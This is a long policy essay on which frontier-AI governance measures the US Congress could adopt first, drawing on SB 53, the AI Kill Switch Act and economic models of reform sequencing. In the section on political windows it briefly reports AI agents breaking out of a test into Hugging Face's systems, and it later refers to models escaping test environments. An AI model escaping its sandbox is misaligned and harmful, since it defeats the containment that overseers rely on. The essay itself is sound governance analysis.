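# Which AI governance measures to adopt first when political windows are short

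## The measures to be ordered and the limits on adopting them

AI governance measures are the duties and powers through which a government supervises the companies that build the most capable AI systems, or frontier models. A legislator who wants such measures typically has a list of seven or eight but only enough floor time and votes to pass one or two. Sequencing means choosing the order in which to adopt the measures, based partly on how each one affects the next. They can pass separately, each through its own committees and votes (ordinary lawmaking), or together in a package that members adopt or reject in one vote.

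The US Congress faces this choice in December 2026. By mid-September, members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote the AI industry (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). In early December, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (AP, 2026) listed the leading ideas: federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reporting, transparency rules and a "kill switch". Members had no clear consensus on which of these to include in a final law.

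### The measures

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025 (SB 53) contains working versions of the lighter measures, but the best American examples of most of the heavier ones are still bills.

A published safety framework is a developer's own account of which dangerous capabilities it watches for, at what point it would act, and what it would then do. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write one, publish it and comply with it, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer is large if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and has annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, in *SB 53* (2025). Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The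 bill's sponsors called the burden minimal, because the companies were already doing most of this voluntarily. The state needs few people to administer the measure, partly because it sets no standard for the framework's content, so a developer can comply by honestly following a weak one. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, developers need only explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk.

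Incident reporting is a duty to tell an authority about serious failures or misuse of a system. California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report, or 24 hours where the threat is imminent. Under the statutory text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Reports go to the Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law, though officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). The paperwork costs the developer little, but filing carries more risk because a report is a written admission that something went wrong. California's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first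 year and $2 million a year afterwards on eight posts to review reports, investigate and enforce. It seems to have made that estimate before the legislature moved the reports to the emergency office, so the figure is only a guide to scale. A weaker version needs no statute. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detection, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026).

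Whistleblower protection bars a developer from silencing or punishing employees who disclose dangers. California protects disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power to act. The measure costs the developer almost nothing unless it retaliates. The state's enforcement costs depend on how many cases arise, and the floor analysts could describe them only as "potentially significant". They also found that the bill did not clearly name the body responsible for enforcing these protections.

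Compute and model registration requires developers and data-centre owners to tell an authority, most naturally a federal department, about large training runs or large holdings of AI chips. The federal government imposed such a duty through President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes how the government used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute on industrial mobilisation, to track the creation of AI models. Filing is a small burden for a company, but the government needs an office that can check the filings and a threshold that stays meaningful. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) objects that many more models than legislators intended will soon pass any fixed compute threshold, and that compute may be a poor proxy for harm.

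An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. The tester may be the developer, a third party, or a government body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. The results may go to the company alone, to the government or to the public, and much of the dispute over evaluation bills is about who should see them. The developer has to provide staff time and access to unreleased models, and may have to delay release by some weeks. The government has to hire people whom the companies also want. Britain's AI Security Institute gets ten times as much funding as CAISI, according to Bullock (2026), a lawyer at LawAI.

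Unlike an evaluation, an audit checks whether the developer does what the law or its own framework says, so the auditor examines records, security and decisions as well as the model. The findings go to the regulator or to the company's board. The developer usually pays the auditor, and the state has to decide who is fit to audit. Dickinson and Frazier warn that a legislature gets "the appearance of oversight, not its reality" if it requires audits without funding people who can read them.

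Stop authority is a legal power to block, pause or reverse the training or release of a model. It requires the developer to keep a working means of shutting its system down, and an official must be able to order its use. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, provides for both. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Building the means of shutdown costs little compared with using it, which stops the developer's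 revenue and the work of every business that has built on the model. Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio told ITPro, for *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, that workflows could fail overnight. Deciding whether to order a shutdown is the hardest judgement that any measure on the list requires of the state, and officials might have only hours to make it.

Some lists add an eighth measure, a right to sue developers for harm. It needs no new agency and works mainly after the event.

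### Why the time is short

The standard account of when governments act comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on interviews with people working on US health and transport policy. Kingdon described three streams that run more or less independently. The first is problems, the conditions that officials have come to think they should act on. The second is proposals, which specialists draft and refine for years, often without anyone adopting them. The third is politics, which includes elections, the national mood and pressure from organised groups. A measure has a real chance only when someone joins all three, and the period in which that is possible is the political window. The window closes when attention moves on, when the people in office change, or when legislators feel that they have dealt with the matter. The order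 of measures therefore matters, because a weak first measure can give legislators that feeling and so close the window.

A problem can open a window through a focusing event, a sudden, visible harm or near-harm that draws political attention. In July 2026 AI agents built on OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part. The problem was vivid and a proposal was ready, but the politics had not changed, and the bill was still in committee at the end of November. The House had only one working week in September before breaking for the midterm elections, as WLRN noted in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill also matched the breach less closely than the timing suggests. It covers incidents outside structured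 testing, in systems offered to third parties, whereas the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, with 56 Senate seats according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so even if Democrats are united, they would need four Republicans. The Trump administration has opposed binding safety mandates, and overriding a veto in the Senate would take eleven Republicans if every senator votes.

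In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht (2026), writing well before the vote, expected a window to open soon after the new Congress convenes in January 2027 and to close around late 2027, when candidates for the presidential primaries start to build their campaigns. People who want to campaign on an issue have a reason not to settle it beforehand. If he is right, Congress will have less than a year, and will spend part of it arguing over which committee has charge of AI. Leicht also expected the pressure to come from a general wish to be seen doing something, which helps a bill pass whether or not it is good.

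### Three meanings of "first"

A measure can be enacted first, in force first, or enforceable first. It is enacted when the legislature passes it, in force when its duties bind companies, and enforceable when an authority can notice a breach and respond to it.

A legislature could enact stop authority before other measures and still have it become usable after them. Lieu wanted Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act in the session that ends in early January 2027. Had it been enacted in December, the department's rules on what shutdown capability companies must keep would fall due 90 days later, so the detailed duties would bind in the spring at the earliest. The power to order a shutdown would be useful only once the department had incident reports to act on and staff who could judge them, and a legislature can't guarantee either by a given date.

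A law can also take years to come into force after it is enacted. Colorado enacted its AI Act, which addresses bias in automated decisions, in May 2024, but *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) recorded that its provisions had been delayed until June 2026 at the earliest. California enacted SB 53 about sixteen months after Colorado's law, but its duties took effect sooner, on 1 January 2026.

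A short window limits only the date of enactment, so legislators can use scarce votes now to pass a measure that starts later. Dickinson and Frazier recommend a sunrise clause, which keeps a statute from taking effect until the agency has the staff or the testing methods to apply it. They intend it to restrain hasty lawmaking, but it would work equally well for those who fear that the votes will be gone by the time the agency has the staff. But opponents can keep the statute from ever taking effect by withholding the agency's funding.

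### Three positions

Bullock and his co-author Christoph Winter want governments to gather information and build capacity first. Because nobody knows how dangerous future systems will be, they argue that governments should develop the ability to respond well in many different futures, a strategy they call radical optionality. Bullock's top priorities are whistleblower protection, reporting duties, transparency and the hiring of technical staff, which he argues would raise security without significantly hindering innovation. Caleb Watney makes the same argument in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*. The best historical support for it comes from the window that ChatGPT opened in late 2022. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, judged that advocates had used that window badly by pursuing binding rules. California's SB 1047, a stronger predecessor of SB 53 with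 audits and shutdown mechanisms, was vetoed by the governor and left behind an organised opposition, while the new government AI safety institutes met little resistance and gained expertise. But the case for starting with information and capacity depends on there being another window, and Leicht granted that anyone who thought this was the only one should have gone further.

Others want strong measures while the window is open. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, together with a pause on advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, as Crowell & Moring reported in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A new advocacy group, Irreplaceable, campaigns for a halt to all frontier development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give Congress time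 to write good law, which reverses the capacity-first order by putting the halt before the learning. Lieu's bill is a milder measure of this kind, since it creates a power that officials might never use. The argument for starting with strong measures is that oversight gets harder as models grow more capable, so a government that begins with reports may use up its political support describing a problem it can no longer control. But restrictions aimed at future dangers impose burdens immediately, while any benefits come later, so they are hard to pass and easy to campaign against.

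People who favor waiting think a bad law that lasts is the larger danger. House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that AI legislation cannot be rushed, and Dickinson and Frazier give the reasoning. They argue that a new statute sets expectations, companies reorganize around it, and a compliance industry grows up whose members want to keep it, so even a poorly designed law becomes hard to remove. One large state's rule can also spread, because companies often apply it everywhere. California's flammability standard for furniture became in effect a national one, and it spread flame-retardant chemicals whose health harms people understood only later. *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (National Law Review, 2025) adds that legislators defend old laws to protect their own reputations. Dickinson and Frazier would leave most cases to the courts, which can apply the existing law of negligence and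 product defects to new facts. Where a statute is unavoidable, they want the sunrise clause, a scheduled review, and a sunset clause, under which the law expires unless the legislature renews it.

The "sticky statutes" argument describes a real mechanism that political scientists call policy feedback, in which an adopted measure affects later politics through interests, institutions and opinion. Its strength varies greatly between measures, depending on how hard each is to undo, politically or economically. A compulsory audit regime creates a profession whose members depend on it for their living, whereas repealing a duty to send a one-page incident report would strand nobody's investment. Bullock's case for starting with information measures helps meet this objection, because they fix few assumptions about the technology and produce the evidence that later legislators would need to avoid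 the errors Dickinson and Frazier fear. Colorado's record is also evidence that stickiness is not inevitable, since its duties were postponed before any industry had formed around them.

The courts are also a limited safeguard because a lawsuit needs a harm that has already happened and a defendant able to pay for it. The harms that stop authority is meant to prevent may leave neither a remedy nor a solvent company. Dickinson and Frazier allow for "targeted, temporary statutes" where new systemic risks emerge, so the remaining disagreement is about whether such risks have emerged and how long the statutes should last. Short windows weaken the case for temporary statutes, because a sunset clause assumes that the legislature will be able to act again when the statute expires. If the window is shut by then, even a measure that has worked well will lapse for lack of the 60 votes needed to renew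 it.

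## Formal models of reform by steps and reform in one package

Economists did much of the formal work on the order of reforms in the 1990s, when governments in Latin America and Eastern Europe had to decide whether to open up their economies gradually or all at once. Their models show what has to be true for a cautious first step to lead to a second, or for a large package to pass at all. One can then ask whether those conditions hold for AI, though the models are too simple to be a basis for choosing a particular AI bill.

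### Why a majority can reject a reform that would benefit it

Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, asked why business owners in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey opposed trade liberalisation until authoritarian governments imposed it, and then became its firmest defenders. They showed that people may oppose a reform because they cannot tell in advance which of them will gain, even if they are otherwise well informed and do not fear risk.

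In their example, scaled here to 100 voters, 40 work in an industry that will certainly gain from the reform and 60 in an industry that will shrink. Each winner gains 0.2 and each loser loses 0.2. Twenty of the workers in the shrinking industry will move successfully into the growing one, so 60 voters gain and a fully informed electorate would pass the reform. But the workers in the shrinking industry don't know which 20 of them will succeed. Each has a one in three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two in three chance of losing it, an expected loss of about 0.067, so all 60 of them vote no. The reform fails even if everyone knows that most voters would gain from it.

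The same uncertainty can lead voters to pass a reform that most of them come to regret. In a second example, 90 voters each expect a small gain of 0.015, although 70 of them will lose. Voters who adopt a bad reform find out how they have fared and can repeal it, but voters who reject a good one learn nothing and so have no reason to vote differently next time. Fernandez and Rodrik checked this with two successive votes. A reform could pass and survive, pass and be repealed, or fail twice, but as long as the two periods were equally long, it never failed first and passed later. The prospect of repeal also reduces a reform's initial support, because people would have to pay to adapt to something that may not last.

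Fernandez and Rodrik doubted that promising to compensate the losers would work, because the winners are a majority once the reform is in place and can stop paying. Voters who foresee this will discount the promise.

Adopted reforms may last longer than this account suggests. *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a comment published under the same title in the same journal, points out that people move into the activities a reform favours and then vote to keep the reform. They include some who would have rejected it at the outset with full information. This is the simplest form of policy feedback, and the compliance industry that Dickinson and Frazier describe is an example.

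The uncertainty about who will gain applies more to businesses that build on frontier models than to the developers of those models. A hospital software firm can't tell whether audits of its supplier would save it from a disaster or only raise its costs, whereas the large developers know that the new duties would fall on them. The assumption that people learn nothing new when a reform is rejected fits AI badly, because companies release new models every few months and incidents happen whether or not Congress acts. Legislators learned something from the Hugging Face breach, for example, without having passed a law. An AI measure that fails one year may therefore pass the next, for reasons that Fernandez and Rodrik's model leaves out.

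### Why a first step can pass where the package fails

*The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1995) gave the standard argument for reform by steps. In its model, a government that wants reform chooses the speed and order, but a majority of the population has to go along with it. As in Fernandez and Rodrik's model, people are unsure how they will fare individually, but they are also unsure whether the reform will work at all. *Transition* (Roland, 2003), a later review of the debate, calls this second kind aggregate uncertainty, meaning that the result for the whole economy may be anything from very good to very bad. Undoing a reform has a cost, which is lower for one step than for a whole programme.

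A voter who is offered the whole package has to weigh the chance that it goes badly, in which case the country must either live with it or pay the full cost of reversing it. If the government offers only the first step, the majority can continue if the early results are good and turn back at a lower cost if they are bad, so the worst outcomes of the full programme count for less in the voter's decision. Economists call the value of being able to change course "option value", and it can make a first step acceptable to people who would have voted against the package.

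Dewatripont and Roland also found that the order of reforms should create constituencies for later ones. This depends on the reforms being complementary, meaning that each works properly only alongside the other. A half-finished programme is then unstable and must be either completed or reversed. People who have gained from the first step will accept an unpopular second one to keep their gains. A government should therefore begin with the measure most likely to produce good results for a majority, because bad early results build support for reversal.

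The order of reforms also affects when companies invest. A firm facing a sweeping reform that may not last has good reason to delay investing until it knows whether the reform will survive, and a smaller first step can reduce what it gains by waiting. In an earlier version of the paper, Dewatripont and Roland (1993) added that this investment can make the reform harder to reverse. Similarly, AI developers might hire incident-response staff and build reporting systems after a modest first law, and then have little reason to campaign for its repeal.

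All of this assumes that the government will get the chance to take the second step. An invented example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose that a package of strict AI measures has a payoff of +10 if a feared risk is real and -8 if it is not. A first step has a payoff of -1 and reveals whether the risk is real. If it is not, the legislature repeals the step, which subtracts another 1 but does less harm than leaving a needless duty in force for years. If the risk is real, the legislature adopts the rest of the package and gets the +10, but only if the political window is still open, which has probability q. If the window has shut, the first step stays in force and achieves nothing more.

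If there is a 40% chance that the risk is real, the package is worth 0.4 × 10 - 0.6 × 8 = -0.8, so it fails. Steps are worth -1 for the first step, plus 0.4 × q × 10 for the chance of completing the programme, minus 0.6 for the chance of having to undo it. The total is 4q - 1.6, which is positive only if q exceeds 0.4. If the chance that the risk is real is 60%, the package is worth 2.8 and steps are worth 6q - 1.4. Both can pass, and the package is the better choice if q is below 0.7.

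| Chance that the risk is real (invented figures) | Package | Steps, q = 0.3 | Steps, q = 0.5 | Steps, q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | -0.8 | -0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 8.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 7.0 |

With these payoffs, someone who puts the chance of the risk below about 18% should reject even the first step. Someone who puts it above about 86% should prefer the package even if the window is certain to stay open. Between those figures, the best choice depends on q. People who want to wait, start with light measures or start with strong ones may therefore disagree more about how likely the danger is and how soon Congress will lose interest than about what laws do.

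The first step can change q. Suppose the chance of the risk is 60% and q is 0.8, so steps are worth 3.4, more than the package. If passing the first step lets legislators feel that they have dealt with AI, and q falls to 0.6, steps are worth only 2.2, less than the package. A first step that creates a constituency raises q, and Dewatripont and Roland's advice about constituencies amounts to choosing such a step.

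The example favors steps by assuming that the first one settles whether the risk is real. A duty to report incidents reveals something only if incidents occur, companies report them honestly and someone in government can interpret them. If the first step reveals nothing, it only delays the package. With a 60% chance of the risk, step one followed by the package is then worth 2.8q - 1, which is at most 1.8. On Leicht's timetable, a reporting law that passes in the spring of 2027 and binds companies by the autumn will also have produced only a few months of reports before the window closes. Repeal needs votes too, so a first step that proves unnecessary may be harder to undo than the example assumes.

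*Primer on Reforms in a Second-Best Ambiguous Environment* (Erbas 2002) derives a similar condition for reforms so rare that nobody can put reliable odds on the results. This is closer to the position with AI than any example with known probabilities. Steps can then beat the package if some of the reforms are not certain to succeed and if, for some of the information that may arrive, the costs of waiting do not outweigh the costs of reversal. In *Gradualism versus Big Bang*, a simulation of growth in transition economies, even small expected chances of reversal made policymakers more inclined towards gradual reform. Neither result supports reform by steps if waiting itself does the damage. An advocate who expects AI systems to escape control within two years will think the harm from waiting outweighs everything else, and these models cannot show that the advocate is wrong.

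A legislature could also vote on both steps now and make the second take effect only if the first shows that the risk is real. In the example, this is worth as much as taking steps with a window that is certain to stay open. Its value is 2.4 when the chance of the risk is 40% and 4.6 when it is 60%, more than the package in both cases. It works like a sunrise clause triggered by a finding about the risk instead of the agency's readiness. But an official has to make that finding under much the same pressure that legislators would have felt in a second vote, and a later Congress can repeal the second step before it begins.

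### When a first step blocks the second

Reform by steps can fail even if the political window never closes. Martinelli and Tommasi (1997), in *Sequencing of Economic Reforms in the Presence of Political Constraints*, modelled a country in deadlock because some reforms hurt well-organised groups with veto power and the government cannot commit to future policy. Under those conditions, only far-reaching reform has any hope of success, even if it is quite costly. Martinelli and Tommasi offered this to explain why several Latin American governments had chosen radical programmes.

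An earlier version, Martinelli and Tommasi's *Economic reforms and political constraints* (1995), refers in its title to the "time inconsistency of gradual sequencing". A plan is time-inconsistent if people who agreed to it at the start will have a reason to abandon it halfway. As a second invented example, suppose federal safety standards are worth +5 to safety advocates and -3 to AI companies. Preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter, is worth +5 to the companies and -3 to the advocates. Each side would gain 2 from having both. If standards came first, the advocates would then block preemption. Expecting this, the companies block the standards. If preemption came first, the advocates would block it for the same reason, so the two measures can pass only in a single vote.

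American politics fits both conditions fairly well. AI companies have no formal veto, but they need to persuade only 41 senators, or the president, to block a bill. One Congress cannot bind the next, so a promise to take up the other half of a bargain after the 2028 election is worth very little.

But this result does not support strict measures in general. In this example, a package gets past the vetoes because it contains something for everyone who could block it. A package consisting only of duties on developers gives them nothing in exchange, and adding more duties makes them fight harder. The ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar propose is far-reaching, but it does not offer something to everyone who could block it. The model also gives no reason to avoid passing small measures separately if they hurt no organised group. Whistleblower protection is such a measure, so there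 is little reason to hold it back as a bargaining chip.

Roland, in *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies*, set out the case for using a window to move fast. Both sides of the debate over Eastern Europe wanted lasting reforms but disagreed about how to get them. Gradualists relied on building support at each stage. Advocates of a "big bang" pointed out that people will accept more than usual during a window, and that a government which moves quickly can constrain its successor. The first point weakens Dewatripont and Roland's strongest argument for steps, which is that they are easier to start, because in a wide enough window the whole package is easy to start too.

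The 2003 review adds another argument for reform in one package, that partial reform creates privileges for particular groups, who then oppose anything that would threaten them. Roland noted that this is hard to reconcile with the other main claim made for the package, that the reforms are all complementary. If half a programme cannot work without the other half, a country has to either complete the reforms or reverse them, so it cannot get stuck partway.

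AI reform can stall partway because most of the light measures work tolerably well alone. A duty to publish a safety framework or report incidents can stay in force for decades without anyone finding that it must be strengthened. This removes the momentum that Dewatripont and Roland's second result relies on. Some groups may also benefit from partial reform, such as a large developer that complies easily with a weak law and cites it as proof that Congress has already acted. A first AI measure therefore needs another source of momentum, perhaps an agency whose staff will press for powers to act on what they find.

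Roland also describes a danger of moving fast, which is that a reform deliberately made hard to reverse may lock a country into a bad result. Advocates who want to bind the next government are counting on their measures being hard to undo, which is what Dickinson and Frazier fear. If those advocates have misjudged the technology, their mistake will be harder to correct.

Early success does not guarantee support for the next step either. In the thesis *Essays on optimal experimentation* (Willems 2012), a chapter written with Sweder van Wijnbergen starts from Fernandez and Rodrik's model and considers a reform that reaches people a few at a time. Everyone knows that 68 of 100 people will gain and 32 will lose by the same amount. If the first 40 all gain, only 28 winners are left among the remaining 60. Each of those 60 now has a less than even chance of gaining, so they turn against the reform,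 and they are a majority. The chapter's most striking example is Slovakia, where voters voted out a reforming government in 2006 while the economy was growing at 6.3%.

This could happen with rules that reach one industry after another, if each industry is waiting to see whether it will be the one that suffers. It matters less for frontier measures, which apply to the same few companies every time. But it counts against the advice to start wherever success is most likely, because observers who know why the government started there will infer that success is less likely in the places it left until later.

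Much of this depends on whether one measure makes another more or less valuable, and economists have worked that out for particular reforms. In *The interaction and sequencing of policy reforms*, Asturias, Hur and colleagues (2016) modelled two trading countries with three obstacles to growth: barriers to starting a firm, barriers to trade, and difficulty in enforcing contracts. In their model, easier entry for new firms and better contract enforcement were complements, so each was worth more when the other was in place. Freer trade was a substitute for either of them, so a country that had already opened to trade gained less from the other two reforms. The best order was to reform trade before contract enforcement.

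Those pairings do not involve AI, but the distinction between complements and substitutes also applies to AI governance measures. Incident reporting and the authority to halt a model look like complements, since an official with that authority needs to know when to use it. Tests run by the developer and tests run by the government are partly substitutes, because each adds less once the other's results are available, unless people distrust the developer's. When measures are substitutes, the order in which they are considered may determine which one the country ends up with. A legislature that has required companies to test their own models has less reason to fund a government laboratory to repeat the work, even if the laboratory would have been the better first choice.

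### Why weak rules on the specialist alone can lower safety

In the models above, a weak first step at worst wastes time and votes. But *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a weak rule could leave AI less safe than no rule would.

The game has two firms. A general-purpose developer makes a base model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. The regulator moves first and announces a minimum level of safety for one firm or both. The developer then chooses how safe to make the model and pays for that work, the specialist adds as much further safety as it chooses, and the two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. If either firm withdraws, both get nothing. In the full game the firms also invest in performance, but the mechanism is easiest to see with safety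 alone.

Let *a* be the safety level that the developer reaches and *b* the level of the finished product. Laufer and colleagues' example sets all the cost and revenue parameters to 1. If the firms also split the revenue equally, the payoffs are:

- developer: *b*/2 - *a*²
- specialist: *b*/2 - (*b* - *a*)²

Because of the squared terms, each extra unit of safety costs a firm more than the last. Without regulation, each firm adds safety until one more unit would cost more than the firm's half of the extra revenue, which happens at 0.25. The finished product has a safety level of 0.5, and each firm earns 0.1875.

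Now the regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.49. The market was already providing 0.5, but the rule changes the developer's choice because the specialist must now reach 0.49 whatever it starts with. Under the same formulas, the developer does best to spend nothing on safety and leave all the safety work to the specialist, who stops at 0.49 and barely breaks even. The developer's payoff rises to 0.245, and the product is slightly less safe than before. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and near the bottom of that range the product loses a quarter of its safety. Below 0.375, the developer would lose too much revenue by cutting back, so the rule does not change its behaviour.

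Laufer and colleagues proved that, in the safety-only game, some weak minimum on the specialist backfires under any division of revenue that gives each firm a share, not only an equal split. The range of harmful minimums is wider when the developer takes a larger share.

The conditions under which the result fails matter more for policy. A minimum is "weak" here if it is at or below the level the firms would have reached anyway. A higher minimum cannot reduce safety unless it is so high that the firms abandon the product. With an equal split, any minimum on the specialist between 0.5 and 2 raises safety to exactly that minimum. The specialist still does badly, because the developer contributes only just enough to keep it in business. In a revised version from June 2025, Laufer and colleagues found no backfiring when the rule applied only to the developer.

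Rules on both firms can leave everyone better off. In the same example, suppose the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1. Safety doubles, and each firm earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. The firms could have made these investments without a law, but neither could trust the other to do its part. Once the developer had paid for a safer base model, the specialist would have gained by adding less than it had promised. The law acts as a commitment device, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason some companies ask for regulation. However, rules on both firms can still backfire if they are weak and fall mainly on the specialist. The revised version solved one instance of the full game for 105,651 pairs of minimum levels and found both harmful and mutually beneficial combinations.

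The order of moves in this game is realistic, since a few developers build the base models, many other firms adapt them, and a developer can read a law before deciding how much to spend on safety. The assumption that safety is a single quantity that either firm can supply is harder to accept. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (2026), Laufer himself points out that a company making medical software cannot easily identify weaknesses inherited from the base model. If the specialist can't make up for what the developer leaves out, a rule that appears to let the developer spend less on safety may leave the specialist with a product it cannot legally sell, and the developer would lose its share of the revenue. The revised paper also notes that adapting a model can undo some of its original safety work, whereas in the game the specialist can only add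 to it.

The game also requires customers to pay for safety. That is plausible for errors in clinical notes, which a hospital will notice. It is much less plausible for the catastrophic risks behind most frontier bills, because the buyer of an AI model gets almost none of the benefit of making it useless to terrorists. If customers pay nothing for that kind of safety, the firms in the game provide none without regulation, so a weak rule can't reduce it. Real developers do spend something on preventing catastrophes, out of conscience or concern for their reputations, but the game doesn't show how a law would affect that spending.

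Laufer's article describes the model as a study of one strategic mechanism. The model does not assess any existing law or show which of audits, liability and taxes is best, but it has some limited bearing on the order of AI measures. The backfiring result counts against starting with the hospitals, banks and software firms that use AI models and leaving the developers until later. That order is attractive because regulators for medicine and finance already exist and the large developers would resist it less. A legislature that wants to begin with the users of AI should put a requirement on developers in the same bill. The result is not an argument against starting with SB 53 or the AI Kill Switch Act, however weak SB 53 may be, because both place their duties on developers.

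## Which measures need others in place first

Congress can vote for any of these measures at any time, but most depend on things that don't exist yet. A report needs an office to receive it, and an audit needs a standard and people qualified to apply it.

The most detailed account of these prerequisites for the United States is *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law on frontier AI. The blueprint asked Congress to adopt the shared requirements of state laws in California, New York and Illinois, to build up CAISI until it could evaluate frontier models before release, and to preempt state laws on the same risks. Khan examines what it would take to implement each provision and argues that the apparent list of duties is really "a sequence with unstated prerequisites".

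### Measures that could start within months

Khan judged published safety frameworks and transparency reports to be the most ready part of the blueprint. The large developers already write them, and Congress could take the list of required contents from SB 53 or the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. SB 53's main duties began only about three months after California's governor signed it.

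Even this measure needs a competent office to administer it. Under the blueprint, a developer would write its own framework, report on its own compliance and decide what to leave out to protect security and trade secrets. An annual audit would not catch an improper omission, because the auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework, not whether the published report was complete. Khan therefore wants developers to file an unredacted copy confidentially with a regulator, and someone to rule on disputed omissions. That would require secure storage and staff who can judge whether an omission protects a trade secret or only hides something embarrassing.

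The Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank laws on corporate and financial misconduct offer templates for whistleblower protection. Congress would still have to choose who may receive a disclosure, who bears the burden of proof in a retaliation case, and where an employee can bring one. The blueprint protects employees who report "severe risks" but doesn't define the term. It also uses the term for evaluations and liability, so one good definition would help all three measures. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, recommend definitions that regulators can update faster than Congress can amend a statute. But a regulator that changes a binding rule normally has to publish the proposal, take comments and give reasons, so this route is faster than passing a new law but still takes time.

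Incident reporting has the widest support. Both OpenAI's blueprint and the draft Great American AI Act from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan include it. It needs a deadline, a named recipient, rules on confidentiality and a threshold for what counts as an incident. Khan expects the threshold to cause the most trouble, since a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. Officials will get too many trivial reports if the threshold is too low and none if it is too high. The duty also works poorly for models whose weights are public, because the developer can't see what other people do with their copies.

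Somebody also has to combine the reports. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no duty to report serious incidents from general-purpose AI in eight of the twenty jurisdictions it covered. Two of the eight, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, had bodies that could have received the reports. None of the twenty had a body responsible for combining reports from different companies, so no authority had the task of noticing when the same fault appeared in several companies' models.

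Incident reports are also hard to interpret without figures on how much AI systems are used. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that incident counts can rise because systems have become more dangerous, because more people use them, or because people have started reporting more. Self-driving cars are the exception, because California requires companies that test them to report collisions and also records the miles they drive, so officials can calculate a rate. By contrast, the AI Incident Database, which relies on the press, held only 75 incidents involving self-driving cars over more than ten years, and the average report arrived 170 days late. A federal reporting law could require usage figures from the start, whereas adding that requirement later might take another vote. Usage figures matter less for catastrophic risks,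 because one report of a model escaping its test environment is informative even if nobody knows how many tests went well.

### Why evaluations and audits take longer

The blueprint would have CAISI evaluate models for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. According to Khan, none of the four has an agreed method of evaluation, and loss of control and recursive self-improvement have no accepted measurement. The blueprint leaves CAISI to develop the methods later, together with the companies it will evaluate. This delays other measures too, because the thresholds, transparency reports and audits all depend on the same measurements. Developing the methods jointly also gives the companies influence over what counts as dangerous, because that largely depends on how the tests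 are designed. Khan accepts that the companies have to contribute, because they have most of the expertise, but wants CAISI to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say.

An evaluator will take time to build even with funding. The Obernolte-Trahan draft implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. Running tests is fairly cheap relative to that budget, but experts are scarce and secure facilities for classified work are harder to provide. CAISI's staff also need security clearances, and other agencies need a way to share what they know about weapons. This may be the slowest part of setting up an evaluation regime, but it may also have the fewest organised opponents, because Congress can pay for all of it without putting a duty on any company.

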